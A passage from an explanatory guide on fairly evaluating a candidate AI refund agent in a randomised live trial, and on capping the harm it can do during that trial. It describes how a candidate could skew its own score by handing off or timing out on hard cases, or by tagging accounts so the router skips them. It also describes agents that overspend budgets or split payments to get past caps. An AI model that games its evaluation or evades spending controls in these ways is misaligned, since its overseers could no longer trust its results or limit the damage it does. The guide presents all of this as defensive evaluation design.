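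The randomised trial assigned 52 officers to the AI tool and 51 to the control. It ran in 16 clinics from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

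The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, perhaps partly because the trial randomised officers rather than patients. With only 103 officers to assign, some clinics had far more patients in one arm than the other. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI arm and 24 in the control arm, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw difference between the arms partly reflects differences between clinics. Assigning thousands of patients individually would have evened out the numbers. In the earlier study, Penda reduced this kind of imbalance by randomising clinicians within each clinic.

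Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so Agweyu and colleagues also planned for a design effect of 1.5, which means enrolling 50% more patients than a trial that assigned patients individually. Even so, the trial was only large enough to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The earlier study had reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but those figures came from doctors' ratings of the notes, not from patient outcomes. OpenAI funded that study and took part in the analysis.

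Some mixing between the arms occurred despite the choice of assignment unit. Officers from both arms worked in the same clinics and could swap advice, which would tend to hide a real effect. In 306 cases, a patient saw officers from both arms. A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access to AI Consult. The refund company can catch such errors by checking the manifest identifier on each request against the arm that the rule assigned.

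### Volunteers, chosen customers and convenient regions

Offering the candidate to volunteers, or to customers whom account managers expect to be understanding if it fails, spoils the comparison if everyone else serves as the control. Both methods are often easier, and they are sensible ways to collect early complaints.

Letting customers volunteer for the candidate arm can make the candidate look better than it is. Suppose two-thirds of refund requests are simple, and the incumbent succeeds on 90% of those and 60% of the hard ones, for its usual 80% overall. Suppose also that volunteers are mostly relaxed customers with small orders, and 90% of their requests are simple. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would succeed on 87% of their requests and appear seven points better. Enrolling more volunteers wouldn't help, because they would bring the same bias.

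People can also volunteer without an invitation. *Taxonomy Of Causes* describes platforms that let testers switch to a version they choose. If that version offers a discount, a user may share the link on a forum, and many bargain hunters will join that arm. The refund company should make sure no link or account setting can override the hash.

The company can still use volunteers if it hashes them into two arms after they sign up. The comparison is then fair, but it applies only to people like those who volunteered. The company can also exclude sensitive customers, such as those with an open legal dispute, if it does so before assignment and from both arms.

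Assigning by region lets one local team supervise the candidate. But if the north gets the candidate and the south gets the control, a postal strike in the south will make the candidate look better. Korom and colleagues found that error rates varied notably between clinics within a single city, so splitting each clinic's staff was better than comparing whole clinics. If the company must assign by region, it needs to randomly assign many regions to each arm.

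Randomising within a population doesn't make that population typical. Agweyu and colleagues caution that a private urban network with regular audits may have had less room for improvement than a rural or public clinic. Likewise, a fair trial on the refund company's British customers is weak evidence of how the candidate would handle requests in Portuguese.

### Checking the size of the arms

A faulty assignment rule often makes the number of customers in each arm differ from the plan by more than chance can explain. Analysts call this a sample ratio mismatch, and they test for it before looking at which version did better.

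Suppose the results of stage 2 contain 10,000 customers in the control arm and 9,600 in the candidate arm, where the company planned equal numbers. The total is 19,600, so each arm should have about 9,800. The chi-square test squares the gap between the actual and expected number in each arm, divides by the expected number, and adds the results:

χ² = (10,000 − 9,800)² / 9,800 + (9,600 − 9,800)² / 9,800 = 4.08 + 4.08 = 8.16

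With two arms, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004, meaning that a sound assignment rule would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a thousand. The ratio alone isn't enough to judge by, because arms of 100 and 96 have the same ratio, but chance would produce at least that gap more than three times in four.

Experimenters disagree about how low the p-value must be before a trial is flagged. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a companion page to *Taxonomy Of Causes*, reports a threshold of 0.01 for its authors' checking tool, which would flag this trial. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* gives a threshold of 0.0005, which would not. With 19,600 customers, the gap between the arms has to exceed about 360 to be flagged at 0.01 and about 490 at 0.0005. A platform that runs thousands of tests needs a strict threshold to avoid constant false alarms,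 and Microsoft says that real faults usually give p-values far below its limit. The refund company runs few trials, so it can use 0.01 and investigate this one.

The test should count the units that were assigned. The earlier Penda study assigned clinicians, and their split of 57 to 49 gives a p-value of about 0.44, which is unremarkable. The two groups had 20,589 and 18,990 visits, a gap that would fail the test by a wide margin if Penda had assigned visits.

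Customers can go missing at any point between assignment and analysis:

- A bug in the assignment software can give one arm too few buckets. In one case that *Taxonomy Of Causes* reports, the control got one bucket fewer than planned out of 1,000 in total. This did little harm, because the missing users were a random sample.
- A slow version can lose people before the software records them. If the refund company counts only customers who received a reply, a candidate that often times out will lose exactly the customers it failed.
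- A filter can remove real people. Microsoft's news site MSN once increased the number of items in a picture carousel from 12 to 16, and engagement seemed to fall. In fact, some users clicked so much that a filter mistook them for bots and deleted them. After the team corrected the filter, the result reversed.
- An analyst can apply a condition that only one arm can meet, such as counting people who used a button that the control doesn't have.

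The refund company can narrow down the cause by hashing its full customer list and counting how many people the rule assigned to each arm. If those counts are nearly equal but the counts in the results are not, the missing customers were lost after assignment.

Mismatches were common even at companies that had worked on the problem for years. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 6% of its tests had one. At LinkedIn, the figure used to be about 10% for triggered tests, which include only users who meet a condition, such as opening a certain page. These are historical figures from two companies, so they don't give a rate for AI trials today.

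The result of a trial with a mismatch can't be trusted as it stands, because the missing customers are rarely typical. *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests calculating the best and worst cases. Suppose the control succeeded on 80% of its 10,000 requests and the candidate on 7,872 of its 9,600, or 82%. The candidate's true rate would be 78.7% if all 400 missing requests had failed and 82.7% if they had all succeeded. The candidate could be worse or better than the control, so the company has to find the fault before it can use the result.

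Arms of equal size can still contain different kinds of customers. If the candidate's arm loses 200 customers with difficult requests and the control's arm loses 200 with easy ones, comparing the counts won't reveal the difference. The company should therefore also compare the arms on facts it recorded before the trial, such as account age, the value of past orders and the number of earlier refunds.

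## What happens if the candidate can influence which cases it handles?

A fair hash determines which version each customer starts with, but the candidate can still pass a difficult request to someone else or lose it. If the company then scores each version on the requests it completed, the candidate has helped choose the cases it is scored on. Candidate-selected routing is any way in which the candidate's behaviour influences which cases it handles or which ones count towards its score.

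Transferring cases to a person is a normal part of customer service. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the support agents of Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. An agent transfers the conversation to a person when the situation falls outside its written routines, when it can't retrieve the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its reply. These rules are sensible, but they tend to remove the harder cases from the agent's record.

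A refund agent has at least seven such paths.

| Path | Example | Cases that tend to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | The agent replies that it can't help with this kind of order | Unusual orders |
| Escalating to a person | It transfers an angry customer to staff | Disputes |
| Handing back to the incumbent | It returns a message it can't interpret | Long or unclear requests |
| Acting only when confident | It pays the obvious refunds and leaves the rest pending | Borderline claims |
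| Timing out | It is still checking the fifth order when time runs out, and the software resends the request elsewhere | Requests with many steps |
| Steering the customer to start again | It asks the customer to open a new chat with the receipt ready | Requests with missing documents |
| Changing the router's settings or inputs | It tags an account as disputed, and the router skips tagged accounts | Whatever the tag covers |

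Refusing a refund that the policy forbids is a decision on the case that the company can score as right or wrong, so it is not on the list.

The candidate can influence its cases in any of these ways without gaming the trial. *Taxonomy Of Causes* reports an experiment in which a new feature crashed an app on an older operating system, and the crash lost the data from those sessions. Developers can also make a candidate more likely to hand back hard requests without noticing. If they try 20 prompts and keep the one with the highest success rate on completed requests, they will tend to favour prompts that hand back more of the hard requests.

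Steering users is the hardest kind of influence to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that how a system routes work among models can change the kinds of tasks people submit, and that old logs don't contain the requests users never sent because the system was slow. Similarly, if a refund agent sends a customer away to find a receipt and the customer never comes back, the request log shows one short, polite chat and no failure.

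### How returning hard cases changes the score

Suppose each arm receives 1,000 cases, of which 700 are easy and 300 are hard. The candidate and the control both succeed on 92% of easy cases and 52% of hard ones, so each would resolve 644 + 156 = 800 cases if it finished everything. But the candidate returns 150 of its hard cases, and the software passes them to the control.

The candidate now finishes 700 easy cases and 150 hard ones, and succeeds on 644 + 78 = 722 of these 850, or 84.9%. The control finishes its own 1,000 cases and the 150 returned ones, and succeeds on 800 + 78 = 878 of 1,150, or 76.3%. The two versions are equally good but appear to differ by 8.6 percentage points. That gap is almost five standard errors, so it would pass an ordinary significance test, and a larger trial would make the false result look more certain.

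The distortion comes from which cases the candidate returns. If it had returned 150 cases at random, about 105 easy and 45 hard, its success rate on the rest would still have been 80%. The same problem arises in medical trials when patients change treatment partway through. *Assessing methods for dealing with treatment switching in randomised controlled trials* warns that excluding these patients is particularly likely to cause bias when their chance of switching depends strongly on how ill they are.

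### Counting each case under its assigned arm

Analysis by assignment counts each outcome under the arm the rule assigned the customer to, regardless of which system finished the case. The 78 returned cases that the control resolved count for the candidate's arm, so that arm gets 722 + 78 = 800 successes out of 1,000. The control's arm also gets 800, so both score 80%, which is correct.

In medicine, analyzing patients in the groups they were assigned to, whatever treatment they received, is called intention to treat. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, explain it with a Brazilian trial that compared high-flow oxygen through the nose with ventilation through a mask in patients with acute respiratory failure. Of 1,766 patients, 117 switched treatments, some because they were getting worse and some because they couldn't tolerate the treatment they were on. If these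 patients were moved to the group whose treatment they switched to, severity of illness would partly determine who was in each group. Leaving them out would make the treatment they abandoned look better, because the patients who remained were healthier.

The refund company can't fix the comparison by dropping the returned cases from both arms, because the two versions may return different kinds of cases. Suppose the control also returns 150 cases, but at random. After the company drops both sets, the candidate scores 84.9% and the control 80%, although they are equally good. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* makes the same objection to comparing only the patients who kept to their treatment. Different treatments are hard to keep to in different ways, and the patient characteristics that matter often aren't measured, so statistical adjustment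 can't be relied on to correct the comparison.

The company should also write down how it will handle cases that have no result. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, notes that many analyses are called intention to treat but differ in how they handle missing outcomes, or exclude people who departed from the protocol. For the refund agent, a strict rule would count any request still unresolved by a fixed deadline as a failure. The company should apply the rule to customers rather than chats, so that a customer who opens a second chat, or phones instead, still has one outcome in one arm.

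### Why a hand-off must also count as a cost

Analysis by assignment removes the false advantage, but it can still understate a weakness. Suppose a worse candidate succeeds on 90% of easy cases and 46% of hard ones. If it finished all 1,000 cases, it would resolve 630 + 138 = 768, or 76.8%. It again returns 150 hard cases, and the incumbent's frozen copy resolves 78 of them.

| Version | Success on the cases it finished | Success by assignment | True success rate |
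|---|---|---|---|
| Equal candidate | 722 of 850 (84.9%) | 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) | 80.0% |
| Worse candidate | 699 of 850 (82.2%) | 777 of 1,000 (77.7%) | 76.8% |
| Frozen control | 878 of 1,150 (76.3%) | 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) | 80.0% |

On the cases it finished, the worse candidate beats the control by almost six points. When we count every case assigned to it, the candidate correctly loses, but by 2.3 points instead of 3.2, because the incumbent's work on the returned cases raises its score. A candidate that returned every case would score 80% on this second measure without doing any work.

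The company therefore needs to count hand-offs as an outcome and price them. Suppose it decides before the trial that an unresolved request costs £20 and a hand-off costs £4, which covers the extra work and the customer's wait. The control hands nothing off and fails on 200 cases, which costs £4,000. The equal candidate also fails on 200 cases, but its 150 hand-offs bring the total to £4,600. The worse candidate costs £5,060, and the candidate that returns everything costs £8,000. Because these prices are a judgement, the company should also report the failure and hand-off rates separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.

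If staff receive the hand-offs, the number of cases can badly understate the work. *The Last Human Gate*, a 2026 analysis of agents that take over human approval work, points out that the share of cases left to people generally differs from the share of work left to them. Suppose 1,000 refund cases include 700 easy ones that take a clerk 5 minutes each and 300 hard ones that take 20, for a total of 9,500 minutes. If the candidate hands off 150 of the hard cases, staff receive 15% of the cases but 32% of the work, or 3,000 minutes. If it also wrongly settles 5% of the 1,000 cases and each takes 30 minutes to put right, repairs add 1,500 minutes, or 16% of the original work.

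In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of hand-offs on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups by employee ID. Of these, 302 supervised an AI agent that began the standardised chats, and took over when it had difficulty. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. Alibaba labelled which chats were suitable for the agent in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same kind of chat across groups.

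Workers took over from the agent in 65% of the 11,069 chats it began. Across all suitable chats, including those that workers finished, the average duration fell by 16.8%. The chats that the agent finished alone were 64.6% shorter than similar chats in the control group, so counting only those would make the reduction look nearly four times as large. Wang and colleagues matched these chats on twelve recorded characteristics, but the ones that never needed a person may have been easier in unrecorded ways.

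Selection made the agent look better on some measures but worse on customer ratings. Ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale across all suitable chats, but by 0.86 points in the chats that the agent finished alone. Looking only at the cases an agent keeps can therefore make it look better or worse than it is, so the company can't correct the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

The effect of a hand-off also depended on the reason for it. When monitoring software escalated a chat because the problem exceeded the agent's abilities, the chat took 19% longer than a comparable one in the control group, with no detectable loss of quality. When the software escalated a chat because the customer was frustrated, it took 41% longer, the rating was 0.93 points lower, and the share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week rose by six percentage points. Workers also sent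 fewer messages after taking over chats with frustrated customers than after other takeovers. The refund example assumed that the incumbent does as well on returned cases as on fresh ones, which would be too optimistic if the candidate had already annoyed the customer. Analyzing cases by the arm they were assigned to includes that damage in the candidate's results.

### Keeping the router away from the candidate

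Correct counting needs a complete record of who started where, and the candidate must have no way to alter it. The company should give the assignment to a separate service that works in this order:

1. The service receives the request and calculates the customer's arm, before either version sees the message.
2. It writes a row to a log with the request, the customer, the arm, the time and the manifest identifier.
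3. It forwards the request to the assigned version.
4. A timer outside both versions waits for a result. If none arrives by the deadline, the service records that there was no answer.
5. Every night, a script checks that each assignment has exactly one recorded ending.

The order of the first three steps matters because a log that begins after delivery will miss failed deliveries. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shopping app that adds videos to a product page. Phones in the treatment group have to download a settings file first, while control phones don't. If the company leaves out phones that fail to download the file, the treatment group loses people with weak connections, who may also buy less. The paper recommends logging five stages: the people the experiment is meant to study, those enrolled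 and assigned to a group, those whose device received the right settings, those who reach the point where the versions differ, and those who experience their assigned version.

For the refund agent, the nightly check adds up the logged outcomes and compares the total with the number of requests assigned. Suppose stage 1 assigned 2,000 requests to the candidate, and the log shows that it finished 1,640, handed 280 to staff, declined 50 and timed out on 20. That makes 1,990, so ten requests are missing and somebody has to find them. Ten is too few for the sample ratio mismatch test to detect, but they could all result from the same serious fault. A faulty router can also misdirect requests, as happened at Anthropic in 2025, so the script should also check the manifest identifiers.

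The candidate must not be able to change the assignment rule or any data the rule uses. For example, if the router excludes customers with an open legal dispute and checks for this on every visit, a candidate that can edit accounts can remove a customer from the trial by adding a tag, possibly for a good reason. The company can prevent this by taking the list of exclusions from a copy made before the trial. The candidate also should not be able to read the rule, for the same reason that the salt is kept secret.

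Lonkar's general reason for this separation is that an agent's configuration can include its own routing rules, so a new version may change the mechanism that produces the evidence about it. His framework lets the process that proposes changes explore freely but gives it no control over the test. He also warns that if a candidate changes which tasks are eligible, comparing both versions on the same stored tasks may no longer be valid, and the company may need matched or randomly assigned groups instead.

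Some companies already let AI agents run experiments. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which agents develop and test changes to an industrial recommender, the software that chooses what to show each user. An Evaluation Agent allocates separate groups of traffic to each experiment. When it has a choice of groups, it uses past results to pick those that were most alike before the experiment. A whitelist of permitted changes stops agents from altering scheduling and serving controls without authorisation, but the agents still choose the traffic that will test their own changes. For the refund trial, assigning cases by a fixed hash is safer than letting an agent choose, because an auditor can recompute every assignment.

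Both arms should have the same fallback, meaning whoever takes over when a version hands off a case. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, cautions that any other care the groups receive can affect outcomes and bias the estimated effect. If the candidate's hand-offs go to senior staff and the control's go to a web form, the trial partly compares staff with a form. The refund company should send hand-offs from both arms to the same team, which should handle them in order of arrival without seeing which arm they came from.

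A smaller problem arises when the candidate and the control share a team. If the candidate hands off many cases, everyone in the queue waits longer, including the control's customers, so the comparison understates the harm. The company should monitor the total wait as well as the difference between the arms. The effect on staff can also be positive. In the Taobao trial, workers whose AI agent took over part of their load finished their other chats 1.8% faster and received slightly higher ratings for them.

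### Comparing only the affected cases

Sometimes a candidate differs from the control on only a few requests, and counting everyone buries the effect in noise. Suppose the only change is a new procedure for damaged goods, which 10% of customers ask about. In stage 2, that is about 1,000 of the 10,000 customers in each arm. If the procedure raises their success rate by five percentage points, the overall rate rises by

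0.10 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points.

With a success rate near 80%, the standard error of the overall difference is about 0.57 points, so the company would probably miss the improvement. Among the damaged-goods customers, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and the effect is almost three times that. The company can multiply this result by 10% to estimate the effect on all customers, with about a tenth of the variance of the overall difference. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule of thumb, that the method reduces the variance about twentyfold if 5% of people are affected.

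The trigger, the condition that selects the affected cases, is safe only if the company computes it the same way in both arms, from information that precedes the candidate's action. It can use the customer's first message or the type of product. For example, the company can run one frozen classifier, a program that sorts messages by topic, on the first message in both arms. "Cases where the agent asked for a photo of the damage" is not a safe trigger, because the two versions may ask different customers. "Cases where the candidate was confident" is worse, because it lets the candidate select its own cases.

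*Taxonomy Of Causes* gives a hypothetical example of a trigger that comes too late. Microsoft changes the search box in Windows, and twice as many people click through to its search engine, Bing. If the analysis begins when people arrive at Bing, the new version has twice as many users as the old one, and the extra users are there because of the change.

Once a customer meets the trigger, the company should count everything that happens to them afterwards. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes this as the more widely used approach, because an effect can appear on days when the customer doesn't meet the trigger again. For example, a customer with a broken lamp may accept the agent's answer on Monday and dispute the charge on Friday.

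In stage 2, the candidate can influence even a customer's first message, because a customer it wrongly refused in stage 1 may describe the next problem differently. Wong and colleagues recommend checking that customers in both arms meet the trigger condition at equal rates. If 10% of the control's customers meet it and only 8% of the candidate's do, the company should fall back on the full comparison.

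A good trigger can also make the comparison of kept cases fair. Suppose a separate rule decides whether the candidate hands off a case, based only on the first message. The company can run that rule on the control's requests without acting on it, and mark the ones the candidate would have handed off. Among the 850 cases the rule would keep, the equal candidate and the control both score 84.9%, while the worse candidate scores 82.2%. This doesn't work if the candidate decides in the middle of a conversation, because the control's conversation will have gone differently by then.

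Some triggers exist in only one arm. If the candidate offers store credit and the customer has to click to accept, nobody knows which control customers would have clicked. Deng and colleagues have a method for this case. They take the customers who were offered the new feature and didn't use it, and weight the control group to resemble them. If the offer had no effect on these people, the difference N between them and the weighted control group should be zero apart from chance. The method subtracts a multiple of that noise from the overall difference D:

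estimate = D − θN, where θ = Cov(D, N) / Var(N).

In one real experiment, this cut the variance by a factor of 60. The method works only if the change didn't affect people who never used it. That may hold for an optional button, but not for a new refund agent that writes every reply.

### When handing off is part of the skill

A reasonable objection is that these rules penalise good judgement. An agent that hands off cases it recognises as beyond its ability is more useful than one that guesses, and a company would be foolish to train it to guess instead.

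The company should test the candidate and its hand-off policy together as one arm. It freezes the confidence threshold in the manifest, lets the candidate hand off cases during the trial, and counts the outcome for every assigned customer. Suppose a candidate equal to the control resolves 722 easy cases itself and hands its 150 hard cases to staff, who resolve 90% of them, or 135. Its arm then resolves 857 cases, or 85.7%. Customers are better off than with the control's 80%, and the company reports the cost of the 150 hand-offs alongside that gain.

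Some of that gain comes from the extra staff work rather than from judgement. If the incumbent handed off 150 cases at random, its success rate would still rise to about 82%. So roughly two of the 5.7 points come from adding people, and 3.7 come from choosing the right cases. A company can measure this directly by adding an arm in which the incumbent hands off the same number of cases at random.

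*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the decision to act or hand off as a choice between two costs. At the prices above, and assuming for simplicity that staff always get it right, a wrong decision costs £20 and a hand-off costs £4. If the agent has a probability p of being right, acting costs £20 × (1 − p) on average, so it should act when p is above 0.8. An agent that overestimates p by 0.1 will act at a true probability of 0.7, where acting costs £6 on average. One that underestimates p by 0.1 will hand off at 0.85, paying £4 to avoid an average loss of £3. The paper proves that the expected cost rises with the size of a systematic error in either direction. Knowing when to hand off is a real skill, but an agent's stated confidence doesn't show that it has that skill.

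At Nubank, the size of the measured improvement depended on the choice of score. Gupta and colleagues tested ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, starting each at 1% of traffic. The baseline could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Later variants could also track deliveries and reissue cards. The AI's satisfaction score rose by 37 points, based on how likely customers said they were to recommend the company after a support conversation. The share of requests resolved without a person rose by 29 points.

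Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can usually raise satisfaction by transferring hard cases or frustrated customers and leaving the AI with easier ones. More transfers can't explain the card-delivery agent's gain, since it resolved more requests without a person. But later variants also learned to detect frustration and escalate sooner, which could have removed some of the worst ratings from the AI's score. Another agent, which explains products, gained 12.3 points in satisfaction while its share of requests resolved without a person fell by 1.5 points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures in requests to the language model, so cases can also leave an agent's record by accident.

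The comparison with people is weaker. The card-delivery agent scored 10 points below Nubank's expert staff, but Nubank measures the two separately, and the staff receive the conversations the agent hands off. If those are harder, the gap on similar cases could be wider than 10 points. To measure each variant's effect on customers, Nubank would need a satisfaction score for everyone assigned to that variant, including those whose conversations a person finished.

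## How is the damage a candidate can do during the trial limited?

Fair assignment and complete counting keep the comparison unbiased, but they don't stop a faulty candidate from paying the wrong people, so the company limits the damage in two ways. An exposure limit sets how many customers the candidate serves (2,000 in stage 1). An effect cap limits what the candidate can do to each customer and to all of them combined.

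The company needs both the exposure limit and the effect cap. If the trial were limited to 2,000 customers but had no effect cap, a misplaced decimal point could still turn a $40 refund into a $4,000 one. A money cap doesn't protect customers whom the candidate wrongly refuses, because refusing a customer costs no money, so only the exposure limit keeps the number of those customers down.

### What to cap

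Lonkar suggests limiting the tools a candidate can use, how often it can use them, the data it can reach, its running time and its resources. The refund agent also needs a limit on how much money it can refund.

| Cap | Possible limit for the refund agent | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read orders and issue refunds, but not edit accounts or delete records | Kinds of damage |
| Number of actions | One refund and 15 tool calls per request | Duplicates and loops |
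| Money | $50 per customer without approval, and $2,000 a day for the whole arm | Wrong refunds |
| Data | Only the records of the customer in the conversation | Leaks between customers |
| Running time | Five minutes per request | Stuck requests |
| Compute | $0.20 of model use per request | The model provider's bill |

The candidate's list of tools matters most, because it decides which of the other caps the company needs. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, distinguishes tools that only read data from tools that can change it. It notes that an agent with a computer and a browser can do anything a person could do with them. The company should therefore give the candidate a narrow refund tool instead of a browser logged in to the payment provider's website.

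Limiting one quantity, such as the number of steps, is a poor way to limit another, such as spending. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) set a spending limit for agents on a task that made them retry repeatedly. Three set-ups that limited only the number of steps or turns overspent in all 30 runs. Two others checked spending after each call to the model, when the money had already been spent, and overspent just as often. Khan ran the models at a setting that makes repeated runs almost identical, so the results show how the fault works rather than how often it occurs.

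Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, from 21 open-source projects. One user lost about $2,150. Khan went looking for such reports, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

### A pooled limit on money

A limit of $50 per customer still allows $100,000 of wrong refunds across 2,000 customers. A pooled limit of $2,000 a day for the whole arm reduces that maximum to $14,000 over the seven days of stage 1. The company should keep the limit per customer as well, so that one persuasive customer can't use up the whole day's limit.

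Nobody knows which refunds are wrong when they are paid, so the pooled limit has to count all of them and leave room for the correct ones. Suppose the incumbent normally pays a group of this size about 60 refunds a day, averaging $25, or $1,500 in total. A limit of $2,000 a day then leaves room for 20 more. In stage 2, each arm gets two and a half times as many requests per day, so a proportional limit would be $5,000 a day, or $70,000 over 14 days. Someone should approve that figure separately, because it is easy to enlarge the cohort without noticing that this also raises the money at risk.

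Ordinary permission rules can't enforce a pooled limit. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives an example rule that lets one named user issue refunds below $500. The system denies everything that no rule permits. The stated requirement was "$500 or less", so the rule would wrongly block a refund of exactly $500, which is a good reason to test caps at their boundaries. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only details of an action that such a rule can read are the inputs to the current call, so it can't take earlier refunds into account. Even the limit of $50 per customer needs a running total, or the candidate could pay the same customer $40 twice.

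Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated what happens when limits apply only to single actions. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy, every order was within its limit, but the company's losses averaged 2.4 times what it was willing to risk. With 1,000 agents, they reached 48 times that amount. These multiples depend on how Mohammadi set up the simulation, but the same thing could happen with refunds if a forum post brings in hundreds of similar claims, because every running copy of the candidate will probably make the same mistake.

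An automatic alarm that stops the agents once losses reach the limit is weaker protection than a shared ledger that approves each order beforehand. In the simulation, losses under the alarm ended slightly over the limit when its data was current, and at 2.2 times the limit when its data was 50 time steps old. The ledger kept losses within the limit in all 300 runs.

### Reserving the money before paying

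A shared total still fails to limit spending if copies of the candidate check it and pay in separate steps. Suppose the daily limit is $2,000, the arm has paid out $1,960, and five copies are each about to pay $40. If all five check the total before any of them pays, each finds $40 left and pays. The day ends at $2,160, although every copy followed the rule. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that agents checking only their own spending can't protect a budget they share.

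The ledger prevents this by reserving the money first:

1. A copy of the candidate asks a gateway, a separate program that controls the payment tool, to refund $40.
2. In one indivisible step, the ledger checks that paid + reserved + $40 ≤ $2,000 and reserves the $40. No other copy can check the total halfway through.
3. If the amount doesn't fit, the gateway blocks the payment and sends the case to staff.
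4. If it fits, the gateway sends the payment with a unique key, so that a retry can't pay the customer twice.
5. The ledger marks the $40 as paid when the payment provider confirms it, or releases the money if the provider confirms that it did not pay and will not do so later.

Khan tested the difference with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units, where each call to the model cost 23. Without a lock on the total, all three agents went ahead and spent 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, they never overspent. But the program couldn't know the cost beforehand and reserved 31 units per call, so only one agent ran, although the budget would have covered two. Refunds avoid this waste because their amounts are known in advance, but compute does not. Some models also bill for hidden reasoning that a limit on the length of the answer doesn't cover, and for those Khan recommends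 relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

Releasing the money reserved for a payment that times out can break the spending limit, as Zhu and Wang (2026) describe in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Suppose the gateway sends the day's last $40 and gets no reply. If the ledger releases the money after a minute, another copy can spend it, and the first payment may still go through. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until there is proof of what happened, however long that takes. If proof never comes, the ledger records the amount as spent. They prove that the limit holds under stated conditions, including that every payment passes through the gateway, and they tested it with deliberate crashes but not in a working business.

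The company could instead divide the $2,000 into fixed quotas, such as $200 for each of ten copies. The copies then need no shared ledger during the day, so one that loses its network connection to the others can still issue refunds. But a copy that has used up its quota can't draw on what the others have left. For a refund service that runs in one place, the shared ledger is usually the better choice.

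Each arm should have its own ledger, just as it has its own limit on calls to the model provider. In one of Mohammadi's tests, a runaway workflow cut the work that a normal workflow could complete to 48%. Giving the runaway workflow a separate, smaller budget raised that to 89%.

### Why the cap must sit outside the candidate

An instruction in the candidate's prompt to pay no more than $2,000 a day doesn't reliably limit its spending. Each copy sees only its own conversations, not the day's total. A customer may also talk it into making an exception, or it may misjudge what it is doing. Mohammadi warns that a compromised agent can split one large payment into small ones, or label a final payment as refundable, so the price and type of each action have to come from trusted software. Zhu and Wang likewise let agents propose spending but not create, settle or release budget.

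Commercial tools for this already exist. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and checks it against rules kept outside the agent's code. Staff can write the rules in ordinary language, and the software translates them into its policy language. The company should test the translated rules, because "$50 per customer" could be mistranslated as "$50 per call".

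The gateway protects the company only if the candidate has no other way to pay, so the gateway alone should hold the password for the payment provider. Agents under test reached outside systems in 2026, and ASD (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate, names poorly enforced boundaries as a risk. The company must therefore verify that the boundary holds. Before stage 1, an engineer can send the gateway requests it should reject, such as a refund of $50.01, a second refund on the same order or a call to a forbidden tool. The engineer should then check the payment provider's records, because a gateway that logs a rejection may still have sent the money.

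### Matching the way of running to the action

Lonkar notes that an agent which only reads and summarises documents can run live on a share of the traffic with few other controls. The refund agent also acts, so the company should decide separately how to run each action. Order lookups can run live. Refunds of up to $50 can run live within the ledger's limits, and larger ones can wait for staff approval. If the candidate tries to close an account, the gateway can log the request without carrying it out, which amounts to shadow running for that action.

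Cybersecurity Dive reports that several countries' cyber agencies, in joint guidance, ask for human approval wherever "the cost of error is high", including for the deletion of critical records. This control weakens when people see a long run of correct proposals, because they tend to stop checking them. A clerk who approves 300 refunds in a row, at two seconds each, probably isn't reading them. IMDA recommends tracking how often staff overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

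Approved refunds should go into a separate account. Mohammadi separates exceptions in the same way, so that approval doesn't raise the ordinary limit. The $14,000 then remains the most the candidate can pay without a person's consent. The company should also save each proposal before staff see it, because a clerk who corrects a bad proposal makes the candidate's arm look better than the candidate is.

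### Setting the risk tier before the evaluation

Lonkar recommends sorting proposed changes into risk tiers that determine the scope and length of the live test, who must approve it and who can order a rollback. In his examples, rewording replies is a low-impact change, changing memory retrieval or task routing is medium, and changing financial workflows or access to sensitive data is high. A higher tier may also require stricter margins and more protected measures.

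The company has to choose the tier before it sees any results, because the team that built the candidate will be tempted to argue after a good offline score that it needs little supervision.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its tier. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists as a common mistake treating prompt changes as low-risk because no code changed. A single sentence in the refund agent's prompt could make it accept every photo as proof of damage. If a changed prompt or model decides who gets paid, the change belongs in the high tier, however short it is. Lonkar's low tier fits a change that affects only the wording of a reply after a separate program has made the decision.

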